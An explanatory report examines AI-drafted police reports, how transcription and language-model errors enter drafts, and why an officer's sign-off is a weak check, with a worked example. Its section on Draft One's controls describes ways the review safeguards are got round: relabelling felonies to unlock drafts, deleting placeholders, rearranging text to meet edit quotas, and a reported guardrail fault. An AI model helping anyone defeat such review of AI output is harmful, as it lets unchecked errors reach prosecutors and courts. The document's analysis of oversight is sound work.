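# AI-drafted police reports and the limits of officer sign-off as a safeguard

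## Police reports, the officer's signature and the software that now writes the draft

In an AI-drafted police report, a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, writes the first version of an officer's account of an incident. It usually works from the audio recorded by the officer's body camera. The officer reads and edits the draft, states that it is accurate and submits it under their own name. Police departments, mostly in the United States, have been adopting this software since 2024. The companies that sell it and several state laws governing it treat the officer's sign-off as the main protection against an inaccurate report. How much protection sign-off gives depends on what the officer can know, what the officer does before signing, and what others can find out afterwards.

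### What an incident report is for

An incident report is the officer's official written account of an event. It consists of a form, with fields for names, addresses, times and offences, and a free-text narrative of what happened and in what order. The software drafts the narrative. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes the report as "generally the only written record" of significant encounters between police and the public.

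The police report matters from the arrest onwards because it records the officer's grounds for making the arrest. A prosecutor who was not at the scene reads it to decide whether to bring charges, and which ones. When police arrest someone without a warrant, a judge must promptly decide whether they had probable cause (reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime), and can do so without hearing witnesses. A judge who sets bail in the first days of a case often has little other information about the facts. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so the two sides usually bargain over the facts as the police reported them, and no trial tests those facts. If there is a trial, it may take place months or years after the event, and the officer will typically rely on the report to testify accurately about the details. Insurers, investigators of police misconduct and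 compilers of crime statistics also use the report.

A police report is sometimes the only testimony a judge sees, especially in misdemeanor cases, according to the law professor Andrew Ferguson, cited in the Associated Press story *Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024). Body camera footage could provide a check on the report, but a single sheriff's office can record thousands of hours of video a month, and most of it goes unwatched, according to the R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026). A prosecutor, a judge and a defence lawyer can therefore all handle a case without seeing the recording that would expose a mistake in the report.

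### What the officer signs

The officer giving the account signs the report, and then a supervisor usually looks at it. The Justice Department's community policing office wrote in an article on AI drafting that the officer's signature "testifies to the accuracy of the document" (COPS Office, 2025). The signature is therefore an attestation, a formal statement that something is true, which the signer may have to answer for.

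The form of the attestation varies with the state, the department and the kind of document. Some reports need only a handwritten or electronic signature, though an officer who knowingly signs a false report risks discipline and, in many places, prosecution. Other documents, commonly the affidavits that support warrants, need an oath before someone authorized to administer it. An officer may also sign a written declaration under penalty of perjury, which doesn't require appearing before anyone but carries much the same punishment for lying as an oath. The same narrative can be attested in more than one of these ways, as when an officer copies paragraphs from an unsworn report into a sworn affidavit. The rules of evidence govern how each form can be used in court.

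Verifying a report, unlike attesting to it, means comparing the text with an independent source, such as the footage or the officer's own notes. Either can happen without the other, as when an officer signs a draft unread or a colleague checks it against the video but doesn't sign it. Stricter attestation wording makes a careless signature riskier for officers and may well make some of them read more slowly, but it gives them no new way to find mistakes.

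The gap between the two acts was narrower when officers wrote their own narratives. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief who advises departments on technology, argues that writing "almost forces you to take inventory of what you know" and of where you learned it (RTI International, *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports*, 2026, a podcast funded by the COPS Office). An officer who signs a report after doing that work is vouching for an account he or she put together. This never guaranteed an accurate report, since officers can misremember or lie. But an officer who receives a finished draft can skip the inventory, and readers can't tell from the signature whether that happened.

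### The products and who uses them

Axon, which makes the Taser and dominates the American market for body cameras, launched Draft One in April 2024. The software transcribes the camera's audio and uses an OpenAI model to turn the transcript into a narrative. According to Police Magazine's *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool* (2024), a draft is available within five minutes of the end of an incident. Murphy and O'Brien describe an early case from Oklahoma City, where Sergeant Matt Gilmore and his dog had searched for a group of suspects for nearly an hour. Draft One produced a report in eight seconds, whereas Gilmore would normally have spent another 30 to 45 minutes writing it.

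Several companies sell rival products. Truleo's Field Notes runs on Amazon's Bedrock service and prompts the officer for details that suit the type of call, such as the names and birth dates of any children at a domestic incident. Mark43, which makes records software for more than 300 public safety agencies, offers ReportAI, which draws on dispatch records as well as camera footage. Policereports.ai and Code Four are start-ups in the same market. Some products need no camera because the officer types in the facts or answers questions in a spoken interview. Axon has added Form One, which fills in the fields of a form but does not write the narrative. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, had early access to it, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026).

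Some officers also use free public chatbots on their own initiative. The Federation of American Scientists memo mentions the practice without estimating how common it is, and warns that these services may train on what users type in and later reveal it to others. A department that does not know officers are using a chatbot also cannot set rules for how they review its drafts.

Nobody has published a count of the departments that use Draft One. Axon declined to give one to Murphy and O'Brien in August 2024. A company spokesperson later told reporters for Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* that the product had handled 100,000 incident reports in its first year. Axon's more recent figures are financial and cover the AI Era Plan, a bundle of several products that includes Draft One. Bookings for the plan were about $750 million in 2025, roughly a tenth of the company's total. In May 2026,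 Axon's president, Joshua Isner, told investors on the *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that AI bookings were up 140% on a year earlier and that nearly all large American police agencies now included AI in their purchases. In August, Axon (2026) reported that revenue from the plan had grown by nearly 700% in a year, from what the company had earlier called a small base.

It is easy to read too much into these numbers. Kennewick, Washington, bought Axon's AI features because a new contract cost about the same with or without them, and the department had not yet switched them on when Proof News spoke to its assistant chief. The "more than 500 agencies" in Axon's *2025 Annual Report* were using Axon Assistant, a voice tool built into the camera that is separate from Draft One. Better figures must exist, since Draft One gives each department a tally of drafts and submitted reports by user, according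 to an Axon product card. Mark43 gave an even looser number, telling Stateline for its 2026 article *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* that dozens of agencies were using, testing or evaluating its AI features.

Public evidence of adoption consists of reports about many individual departments. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) found pilots from California to Hawaii, including one in San Francisco for citations and lower-level cases. Portage, Michigan, was using Draft One in October 2026, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group critical of the technology, calls Draft One the most popular tool of its kind and attributes much of its spread to bundling with body cameras.

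Departments also differ in which cases they use the software for. In 2024 Oklahoma City limited it to minor incidents that led to no arrest, while Lafayette let officers use it on any case. Boulder, Colorado, started with minor incidents and then opened it to everything, including a violent domestic case and a sexual assault. The same sign-off applies whether an error is in a lost-property report or a sexual assault report.

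### The case for the software

A survey cited in the Federation of American Scientists memo found that 62% of officers spend more than two hours a day on reports and 14% spend more than four. When Axon launched Draft One, it estimated that officers spend up to 15 hours a week on them. Many departments cannot hire enough officers to make up for this time. In a 2025 survey by the trade site Police1, cited by Axios, about 75% of officers said that understaffing had delayed their backup in emergencies. An Axon manager told Police Magazine of a commander who had the money for ten more officers, could not fill the posts, and recommended Draft One to his chief instead. The software is meant to relieve a real shortage, but whether it saves time is disputed, and the best-known trial found no saving.

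The software may also write better reports than officers do unaided. Few people join the police to write, and an unclear report can cause a sound case to fail. Gilmore told Murphy and O'Brien that the draft was better than anything he could have written. A detective in the same department told the COPS Office that using the tool had improved his writing even when he worked without it. Axon also ran a blind comparison in which 24 outside experts rated Draft One narratives equal to or better than officers' own on completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence. The comparison did not measure accuracy. Officers' reports also contain errors, and Ferguson, who worries about the software, told the Associated Press that it was an open question whether human or AI-drafted reports are more reliable.

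The strongest argument may be that a recording preserves remarks an officer never noticed or has since forgotten. Gilmore did not remember hearing another officer mention the color of the suspects' car, but the draft included it. Officers who know that the draft will be based on recorded audio also start to describe aloud what they see. Mike Collier, Portage's assistant chief, told the Daily Press that this habit makes reports more accurate.

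Since launching these tools, vendors' main response to the worry that language models make things up has been that a human officer reviews and approves every report. In its April 2024 announcement, Axon listed this first among Draft One's safeguards, saying that officers must sign off on a report's accuracy before it goes to the next round of human review. Truleo's chief executive, Anthony Tassone, has described the same requirement for Field Notes. Police departments repeat the assurance to the public. A Boulder police spokesperson told Westword, a Denver newspaper, that every report is "100 percent the responsibility" of the officer who authors it.

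That makes clear who takes the blame for errors, but not how the responsible officer would notice one. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) granted that careful review would catch the software's mistakes in an ideal world, but asked how many would get through in this one. Ron Wiles, who heads the Michigan Association of Chiefs of Police and does not oppose the tools, made a similar point, telling the Daily Press that the officer still has to take the time to vet the report properly.

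### Three conditions for a review that protects anyone

A review can work as a safeguard against error only if three things hold.

1. The reviewer has an independent way to know what is true. This can be a clear memory of the event, notes from the scene or the footage itself. The draft cannot serve as evidence for its own accuracy. Gilmore called his report "100% accurate", yet he could not have confirmed the color of the car from memory. For that he would have needed the recording or the colleague who spoke.
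2. The reviewer actually checks. Reading for style is not enough, and neither is filling in the blanks. Anthony Berghammer, a data scientist at RTI International, describes the temptation from the user's side: the draft "reads better than anything I could write", so a skim seems sufficient.
3. The check leaves a trace from which other people can tell that it took place. The EFF reported in 2025, after going through public records from departments that use Draft One, that it was often impossible to tell which parts of a report came from the software and which from the officer. Even a perfect record of authorship would fall short here. An officer who compares a draft with the footage and finds nothing to correct submits the same words as an officer who never looked.

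A signature can be valid even when all three are missing. In work described in the Federation of American Scientists memo, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave an AI system an account of an assault in which the victim did not go to a medical facility, with no reason stated. In the resulting report, the victim refused transport. Suppose the same sentence appears in a real draft. The signing officer spent the call in another room with the suspect, and he and his camera picked up only "no transport" over the radio. He can't tell from that whether the victim refused, the ambulance crew saw no need, or a relative offered to drive. At the end of the shift he skims the draft, which sounds right, fills in a badge number and signs. The system stores his name, the time and the final text, exactly as it would have if he had telephoned the ambulance crew to ask.

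The officer has not lied or broken any rule about who must sign. But a prosecutor may conclude from the report that the injuries were slight or that the victim was uncooperative, and a defence lawyer may use the sentence to argue both.

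## From body camera audio to draft: how the text is made and where errors enter

Several programs run in sequence to produce an AI draft. One transcribes the camera's audio, another assigns the words to speakers, and a language model rewrites the result as a narrative. The language model usually receives only the transcript, so it can't check the audio to correct earlier mistakes. Six kinds of error can enter: misheard words, words assigned to the wrong speaker, background sound treated as part of the event, omission of anything nobody said aloud, invented details, and misinterpreted meaning. An officer can find some of these errors by replaying the recording, but others leave no trace in it.

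The most detailed public account of a commercial system comes from Axon's staff. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang et al., 2025) describes software, evidently Draft One, that 326 police agencies were piloting at the time. Once the footage is in Axon's evidence store, the officer enters some details about the incident and requests a draft. A speech recognition service transcribes the audio, and a language model uses the transcript and Axon's instructions to write the draft. The paper gives no error rate for the transcripts or the drafts.

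### What the microphone picks up

A body camera usually sits on the officer's chest, with its microphone close to their mouth. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025), which describes a research system for analysing camera footage, reports that officers' voices often come through more clearly than civilians' and that this can make the transcription of civilians' speech less accurate. The drafting software therefore tends to get a better record of what the officer, who will review the draft, said than of what the suspect or victim said. Accuracy also fell when people talked over one another, which happens most in the tense, complicated incidents where the report matters most.

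The microphone also records passing cars, bystanders, televisions and the officer's own radio. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that such noise gets into their transcripts. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (Vishnoi, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system for body camera audio. Noise reduction helped the software tell speakers apart but made the transcription worse, even though the result sounded cleaner to a human listener. The researchers attribute this to the filter also removing fine detail in the speech that the recognition model relies on. They therefore processed each recording twice, with noise reduction for identifying speakers and only a volume adjustment for transcribing words. They tested the system on only eight recordings, four of them from body cameras.

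### From sound to words

Researchers score speech recognition by its word error rate (WER). They compare the machine's transcript with a careful human one, count the words that the machine substituted (S), dropped (D) or inserted (I), and divide by the number of words in the human transcript (N):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

This formula gives every word the same weight. If a man says "I did not touch her" and the transcript reads "I did touch her", that is one error in five words. In a 500-word statement, omitting that "not" adds 0.2 percentage points to the error rate, as much as omitting a "the".

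Two 2026 studies of speech recognition on police audio found very different word error rates. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested four systems on 27 publicly released body camera recordings from British police forces, 118 minutes in all. The best system had an error rate of 5.7% and the worst 13.7%. *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data* (Molloy, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tested three freely available models on Baltimore police radio traffic and found average rates of 48%, 60% and 68%. OpenAI's Whisper-large-v2 had the lowest rate of the three, ahead of its successor.

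Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the recordings and the scoring. Police radio is noisy, abrupt and full of codes. Molloy and colleagues also averaged the error rate over individual clips, so one wrong word in a two-word clip counts as a 50% error rate. Mustafa and Husain excluded passages that their human transcribers could not make out. They also built their reference transcripts by correcting Whisper's output, which may lower the measured error rates of systems whose output resembles Whisper's. Neither result is an error rate for Draft One or any other report-writing product. Body camera audio resembles the British recordings more closely, but it also contains police radio.

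The Baltimore errors also followed a pattern. Whisper most often missed the words police use most, including "10", "4" and "9", which make up the ten-codes officers use as shorthand, and "adam", which stands for the letter A. Training the model further on police recordings left similar gaps. Errors like these do not average out, so Molloy and colleagues could get statistically valid word counts from machine transcripts alone for only 43% of the police terms they checked. An earlier study of Chicago police radio, *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024), lists "two" transcribed as "twenty" among the most common errors of a later Whisper model. When a language model receives "twenty", nothing marks the word as an error, and the model will write a fluent sentence that includes it.

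Axon's form-filling tool, Form One, got names and license plates wrong even when someone had stated them clearly on the footage, according to police emails that Forbes obtained and Techdirt quoted. Axon responded that the department had an early version.

There is much less evidence on accents and dialects. Nobody appears to have published error rates for body camera audio by speaker group. Mustafa and Husain chose not to label the race or ethnicity of the people in their recordings, so they warn that finding no disparity doesn't show that none exists. They cite the best-known general study, by Allison Koenecke and colleagues in 2020, in which five commercial speech recognition systems got an average of 35% of Black speakers' words wrong and 19% of white speakers'. Those systems are now old, and the gap may be quite different today.

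Axon has said that its own studies found no statistically significant difference between races in the completeness, consistency or severity of wording of Draft One's output. Those measures don't show whether the software transcribed speakers' words correctly. The company promised a fuller report in April 2024, but Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports that the newspaper looked for one and could not find it. Boulder's police chief told the COPS Office that Axon had shown his department a video in which the software perfectly transcribed an officer with a heavy southern accent. The video showed only one officer, who was presumably speaking close to his own microphone. An Oklahoma City report from the same article included the English-speaking victim's half of the conversation but no dialogue from a person who spoke no English.

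### Whose words they are

A transcript is of little use in a police report unless it shows who said what, so the software must also match speech to speakers, a step known as diarization. It typically converts short stretches of speech into numerical descriptions of the voice and groups the similar ones. The system that Vishnoi and colleagues built then assigns each word to the speaker whose stretch of speech overlaps it longest, or to the speaker of the nearest stretch if none overlaps. A quick "no" right after a question, or words shouted by two people at once, can easily be attributed to the wrong person.

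Software seems to be worse at identifying who is speaking than at transcribing the words. In Mustafa and Husain's test, the system with the 5.7% word error rate still failed to match 27.7% of utterances to the right kind of speaker, and the worst system failed on 47.6%. These figures include utterances that the software missed altogether, but the systems only had to sort speakers into officers, members of the public and others. In a domestic dispute, the suspect and the victim are both members of the public, so a system could score perfectly and still swap them.

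Mustafa and Husain count another person's threats among the worst things a record could wrongly attribute to a suspect. The only error in such a record is the speaker's name. The words are on the recording, and the officer may well remember hearing the threat.

### What the language model does with the transcript

Before the transcript reaches the language model, the vendor adds its own instructions, which the officer does not normally see. Anthony Berghammer, the data scientist on the RTI International podcast, calls them part of each vendor's "secret sauce". The instructions can be as simple as telling the model it is an expert in policing. Axon's contain detailed requirements for quality and safety, according to Kulkarni and colleagues, but their paper does not include the text. Officers do control some settings. Draft One and Code Four let them choose the level of detail, from a short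 synopsis, which leaves more out, to a blow-by-blow account.

The officer also enters the incident type and the seriousness of the charge, such as misdemeanor or felony. In Axon's system, these entries "do not play any role in generating the draft", Kulkarni and colleagues write. The system also does not predict the offence or whether the officer made an arrest. Axon wants to keep the model from slanting the draft toward a conclusion about the suspect. This is a sensible precaution, since a model given the words "felony assault" might describe a shove as a blow. But an arrest may then be missing from the draft unless somebody mentioned it aloud. According to the COPS Office article, however, both Draft One and Truleo's Field Notes provide templates for each incident type, with matching questions. The two accounts are consistent if the incident type affects only the questions put to the officer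 and not the narrative.

The model then writes the narrative a fragment at a time, choosing a likely continuation of the instructions, the transcript and the text so far. It has to turn broken, overlapping talk into an orderly past-tense account, but the transcript seldom contains everything the account needs. Axon instructs the model to leave a placeholder, a bracketed gap marked INSERT, where information is missing. If the model fills the gap itself, it invents details. In a police pilot in Hertfordshire, England, a draft witness statement said a woman was of average height with brown hair, though nobody in the interview had described her.

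Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, cite that case in a study of how language models could affect prosecutions in England and Wales. They identify 17 risks and give 42 examples of what could follow, most of them reasoned from how the tools and the courts work, not observed in real cases. Several concern changes that a reader could take for good editing:

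- A model may drop or soften profanity because of its built-in safeguards. The exact words can decide whether someone committed an offence, or whether an officer made a lawful arrest.
- Slang, local dialect and the speech of people with learning difficulties may come out as something the speaker did not mean.
- Two officers' accounts of one incident may become nearly identical, which lets a defence lawyer suggest that the officers colluded.
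- Some systems use a language model to tidy the transcript before drafting begins. Unless developers have trained the model for that task, it can introduce more errors than it removes.

Calder and colleagues point out that these errors can help either the prosecution or the defence. An invented detail may make a weak case look strong enough to charge. In a strong case, it may help the defence discredit an honest witness, who then has to explain why their statement doesn't match their testimony.

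A model can also transcribe every word correctly and still misread what the speaker meant. The EFF (2025) asked how Draft One would treat a person who says "yeah" throughout a conversation just to show that they are listening. A draft could record that as agreement, or even a confession. The group raised the same doubt about slang, which a model might take literally, and about the phrase "the subject made a threatening gesture", which an audio-only system could write only by guessing. The EFF raised these as questions, not as documented failures. Still, the verb a draft uses for "yeah" matters, because "acknowledged", "agreed" and "admitted" have very different consequences for the person who said it.

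### What nobody said aloud

Even a draft that contains only what was heard lacks much of what an officer needs to report. An audio-only system gets no information about gestures, facial expressions, how far apart two people stood, what one of them was holding, whether anyone was bleeding or whether the room smelled of alcohol. It also lacks what the officer knew before arriving or thought while there, which may be the whole legal basis for a search. Drafts can also include things that were not heard. Jason Lucas, an Oklahoma City detective who likes the software, told the COPS Office that everything in an AI-generated report "was heard; it's not creating evidence", but the Hertfordshire description is a counterexample from another tool.

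According to an explanatory document from Axon (2025) about analysing officers' edits, officers' additions to a draft may include physical evidence, lists of stolen property, vehicle descriptions, identifications of the people involved, charges and court dates.

Officers can supply many of the missing facts by describing the scene aloud. But if an officer says "he appears to be drunk" and the draft repeats it, replaying the audio confirms only that the officer said so. Boulder's chief said that the footage would either support or undercut the remark. Officers are also least able to narrate during a fight or a chase, when distance and movement matter most.

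Some newer products also analyse the body camera's video. One of them, Code Four, has been tried by several Utah departments. In principle, video gives the model access to visual details such as a raised fist or a television in the corner, but it is unclear how well this works in practice. Mustafa and Husain knew of no earlier published test of AI that analyses body camera video. They tested three general-purpose models and one system of their own design, which no police force has used, but not Code Four.

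The systems had to list events such as a Taser being fired or a person being restrained, and an automated judge then checked each event against the recording. The judge rejected 13.6% of the best system's events and 29.5% of the worst system's. The rejected events included duplicated, uncertain and partly supported ones as well as inventions. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 sample events. All four systems did worse on long recordings and worst on those dominated by shouting or crowd noise. The recordings were few and unusually dramatic, so the rates may not apply to an ordinary patrol shift. Mustafa and Husain concluded that people should check every output against the footage before it enters a police record.

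Adding video still leaves the record incomplete. A chest-mounted camera can face a wall or another person's jacket during a struggle. It also can't record a smell or an officer's reasons.

### The officer who turned into a frog

The best-known error in an AI-drafted police report comes from Utah. In December 2025, FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* reported that software being tested in Heber City had written a report in which an officer turned into a frog. Sergeant Rick Keel explained that the body camera had picked up a Disney film, *The Princess and the Frog*, playing in the background. "That's when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports," he said. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) spread this version nationally.

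The details of this widely repeated story are uncertain. According to the Park Record, Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, had told the city council about the frog in late October, before his own department's trial began. He said he had heard about it from his son-in-law, an officer in West Jordan, another Utah city. In his version, the film was a *Harry Potter* movie, and a magic book also appeared and began granting wishes. It is also unclear which program was responsible. Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog...* (2026) attributes the error to Draft One, while FOX 13's story moves straight from the frog to Code Four without stating which program produced the error. Both police accounts agree that the error occurred because the software treated a film's soundtrack as part of the incident.

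Sever recalled reading the report and thinking, "Man, this really looks like an officer wrote it", until he reached the part about the frog. That first impression is more worrying than the frog itself. Anyone could tell that the officer did not become a frog, even without the footage or any memory of the call, but a plausible error fits the rest of the report and gives the reader no reason to stop. For example, prosecutors near Seattle have described an otherwise good report that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene.

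The same fault can produce an obvious error or a plausible one. If the television in that room had been showing a crime drama and a character had shouted that he had a gun, the draft might have included a man shouting that he had a gun, which would not have seemed out of place in a police report. The frog error became an anecdote because it was funny, and it was funny because anyone could see that it was wrong. The story therefore doesn't prove that officers catch the software's mistakes, since it doesn't show how many plausible errors they missed in the same month.

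Heber City kept using AI-drafted reports. In May 2026, Sever told the local radio station KPCW that he thought they were better than what his officers had written before (*Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing*, 2026).

### A worked example

In this invented case, a neighbor calls the police about shouting in an apartment. An officer arrives ten minutes later and finds a woman and her brother in the living room. An audio-only product turns part of the conversation into these eight lines.

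| Line | Speaker label | Words in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officer | What happened tonight? |
| 2 | Speaker 1 | He grabbed me right here, and he threw my phone. |
| 3 | Officer | Sir, she says you grabbed her and threw her phone. |
| 4 | Speaker 2 | Yeah, okay. |
| 5 | Officer | How long have you been here? |
| 6 | Speaker 2 | Twenty minutes. |
| 7 | Speaker 2 | I swear I'll kill you. |
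| 8 | Officer | Turn around for me. |

The language model turns them into a six-sentence draft. The table shows each sentence alongside what happened and the evidence that could show whether the sentence is accurate.

| Sentence in the draft | What happened | What could confirm or correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The female stated that the male grabbed her by the arm and threw her phone. | She pointed to her shoulder. | Audio confirms the accusation. Only video or the officer's memory can show where she pointed. |
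| The male admitted to this. | He said "yeah" to show that he was listening. | Audio gives the word and the tone. Someone would have to ask him what he meant. |
| He stated that he had been in the apartment for twenty minutes. | He said "two minutes". | Audio. |
| The male then threatened to kill the female. | She threatened him. | Audio, if the voices are easy to tell apart, or video, if her face is in the frame. |
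| The female had [INSERT: describe injuries]. | She had a scraped elbow, which nobody mentioned. | Video, if the angle and light allow. Otherwise only the officer's memory. |
| I placed the male in handcuffs because of the threat. | The officer patted him down for weapons and did not handcuff him. | Video or memory for the handcuffs. Only the officer's memory for the reason. |

Nothing in the draft is absurd, and each mistake makes the brother look worse. The number matters most, because twenty minutes would put him in the apartment when the neighbor called, while two would mean he arrived after the shouting the neighbor reported. The officer heard him say the number but may not remember it at the end of a shift, and "twenty" will not look wrong. Replaying a few seconds of audio would show which number he said.

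The brother also had a fresh scratch on his neck, which might suggest that the woman attacked him. The officer saw it but did not mention it aloud, so it is not in the transcript. The draft has no sentence about the scratch to correct, and its only placeholder is for the woman's injuries, so the scratch will get into the report only if the officer remembers it without a prompt.

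## The controls built into the sign-off screen

Axon designed Draft One to slow officers down between receiving a draft and submitting a report. Noah Spitzer-Williams, the product's manager, said in Police Magazine's *Axon's Report Generator* (2024) that the company wanted to save officers time, but "it shouldn't be too easy to breeze through the experience". The controls make an officer fill gaps, delete sentences, change words or type a name, but none of them makes the officer play the recording.

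After the officer chooses the footage and classifies the incident, Draft One suggests details to include. The officer can add them by voice or keyboard, or skip them. The software then shows a preview of the draft, which the officer either discards or inserts into an editor. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the controls at these steps and how much an agency's administrators can change them.

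| Control | As Axon supplies it | What administrators can change |
|---|---|---|
| Incident limits | No drafts for felonies or arrests | Lift these blocks, or add others by incident type or charge |
| Placeholders | Appear wherever the model leaves a gap | No setting listed |
| Planted errors | Optional | Turn them on or off |
| Minimum change | Optional | Require or only recommend changes to 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words |
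| Acknowledgement | Officer must type their name | The wording |
| AI label | Optional header or footer | Turn it on and choose the text, though officers can still delete it |

### Limits on the type of incident

Spitzer-Williams told Police Magazine that Draft One performs "just fine" on felonies and arrests. Axon blocks those uses by default because it wants agencies to choose them explicitly, given the stakes. By September 2024, five months after the launch, many agencies had enabled them. He thought someone had probably also used the software for a critical incident, a category that includes police shootings.

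The block depends on what the officer enters. An officer who is refused a draft of a felony report can change the entry to a misdemeanor and ask again. Axon anticipates this in its guide and notes that the audit trail will show both requests, but a supervisor has to check the trail to see them.

A limit based on charges can also let through reports with a lot at stake. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida allows Draft One only for incidents with no criminal charge. As a result, many of its AI-drafted reports concern mental health calls and domestic disputes, as EFF found from the office's records. If deputies later return to the same home, a prosecutor may read the first report closely.

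### Placeholders

Axon says placeholders keep the model from inventing details, such as a suspect's height, and make the officer proofread. The first claim is reasonable, since a visible gap does less harm than a made-up height, but the claim about proofreading is weaker.

An officer who tries to submit a report with a placeholder still in it gets an error message. One click selects the whole bracket, and the officer can then type over it or delete it. Police Magazine's report on the launch listed deletion as one of the two accepted ways to deal with a placeholder. Deletion is often the right choice, because the model may insert placeholders for details that nobody needs. But officers can also delete a placeholder because they can't remember the answer or don't want to look it up. In the invented apartment case, the officer could delete the unfinished sentence about the woman's injuries.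 The report would then contain nothing about injuries, and a prosecutor would have no sign that the draft had included a placeholder for them.

Placeholders also direct attention to the gaps that the model detected, but errors can occur anywhere in the draft. Westword's *RoboCop on Patrol* describes a demonstration in which Officer Craig Smith of Arvada, Colorado, took a stolen-car report from a department intern. Every paragraph of the draft ended with a bracketed instruction, but the two factual mistakes were outside the brackets. The intern had spelled her invented surname M-A-R-T-I-N-E-S, which the draft gave as "Martinez", and a vape pen left in the car became a "bank pen".

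Smith caught both, but he was working from a seven-and-a-half-minute conversation that had just ended, and he was demonstrating the software to a journalist. "Bank pen" is strange enough to make any reader pause, but "Martinez" is the more common spelling, so he could catch it only by remembering or checking. An officer writing up the fourth call of a shift may do neither. Ferguson's *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025) describes officers filling in "the blanks of a few facts" before they submit the edited version. If that becomes the habit, which parts of the draft an officer examines will in effect depend on where the model leaves blanks.

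### A minimum number of changes

Agencies can also require officers to change at least a set share of the draft. For a 400-word draft, which is within Draft One's standard length of 300 to 500 words, the lowest threshold is 40 words and the highest is 160. Under Axon's rules, deleting a planted error or a placeholder's original text doesn't count toward the total, but new text typed in place of a placeholder does.

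Deleting or moving any other words also counts, so an officer can reach 40 words by swapping two paragraphs or cutting a true sentence, without writing anything. Agencies can also choose a softer version of the setting, in which a pop-up recommends more changes but the officer can submit anyway.

The number of words changed is also a poor measure of how carefully an officer has checked a draft. Correcting "twenty minutes" to "two minutes" changes one word of a 400-word draft, or a quarter of one percent, but it is the most important correction in the apartment case. Axon advises officers to supply missing details before the software writes the draft, so that less needs fixing later. An officer who follows that advice still faces the same quota and may have to rearrange accurate sentences to meet it.

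### Planted errors

One control is a setting that inserts false sentences into the draft for the officer to remove. Axon's examples include a spy network of "highly trained squirrels" and a game of rock-paper-scissors that decides a suspect's fate. The sentences appear when the officer inserts the draft into the editor, not in the preview. The software blocks copying or submitting the text until the officer deletes them.

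An officer who removes the squirrels has evidently looked through the text, at least as far as the squirrels. This is worth something, because it rules out submitting a draft completely unread. It does not separate an officer who compared the draft with the footage from one who only read it, since both will notice squirrels. The point can be put as a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{checked} \mid \text{caught})}{P(\text{only read} \mid \text{caught})} = \frac{P(\text{caught} \mid \text{checked})}{P(\text{caught} \mid \text{only read})} \times \frac{P(\text{checked})}{P(\text{only read})}$$

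Suppose half of a department's officers check their drafts against the recording and half only read them. (These numbers are invented.) If checkers catch a planted absurd sentence 100% of the time and readers catch it 98% of the time, an officer who catches it has a 50.5% chance of being a checker, up from 50% before the test. If the planted sentence is plausible, and checkers catch it 90% of the time and readers 10%, an officer who catches it has a 90% chance of being a checker.

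Airports have used a test of the second kind for more than two decades. Software inserts a stored image of a gun, a knife or a bomb into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. The machine reveals that the image was a test after the screener responds or fails to respond. Managers can calculate how often each screener finds the test items.

Laboratory research suggests why such tests might help. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in *Nature* in 2005 that people searching for a target in cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe and other colleagues later found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners. With test images, screeners see apparent threats more often, which may keep them looking. It is much harder to establish whether they also find more real bombs, because there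 are so few to find.

The same reasoning gives some support to planting errors in police reports. If an officer's last fifty drafts were fine, a squirrel in the fifty-first may interrupt the habit of approving them. But a test gun looks like a real gun, so a screener needs the same skill to find either, while a squirrel is much easier to spot than a realistic error. Airports also record misses. Draft One's control ensures that the planted errors are removed before a report goes through, so the finished report doesn't show whether the officer missed them at first. The audit entries in Axon's guide cover requests for drafts and signatures, but not failed attempts to submit, so a department can't use them to identify those officers.

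There is some direct evidence that officers miss plausible errors. Carnegie Mellon researchers asked experienced officers to correct prewritten reports containing invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order, according to the Federation of American Scientists memo. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. This was a university exercise, and the officers had no training in editing AI-generated text, so trained officers might do better on real cases. The memo suggests planting errors of the kind AI tends to make and monitoring whether officers correct them. It also notes that Axon's version may be less effective because its planted errors are so unlike real ones, though nobody has tested this.

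Realistic planted errors would be risky. If an officer missed one and the software failed to remove it, the department would have put a false statement into its own evidence. Axon's guardrails have failed before. EFF learned from police records in Frederick, Colorado, that Axon had told the department its engineers had found a software fault in the guardrails meant to deter officers from submitting drafts unread. Officers had got around the guardrails at least three times. EFF's account does not identify which guardrail failed. A planted squirrel left in a report because of such a fault would be embarrassing, but an invented knife could lead to a more serious charge. Axon may therefore have a good reason to keep its planted errors absurd, even though this makes them a worse test.

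No one has published a count of how many agencies plant errors or require a minimum number of changes. Westword found that Frederick and Wheat Ridge used the planted errors, while Arvada and Westminster had turned them off. Four departments around Denver are too few to estimate a national rate. Axon hosts the settings, so it could presumably count the agencies that use each one.

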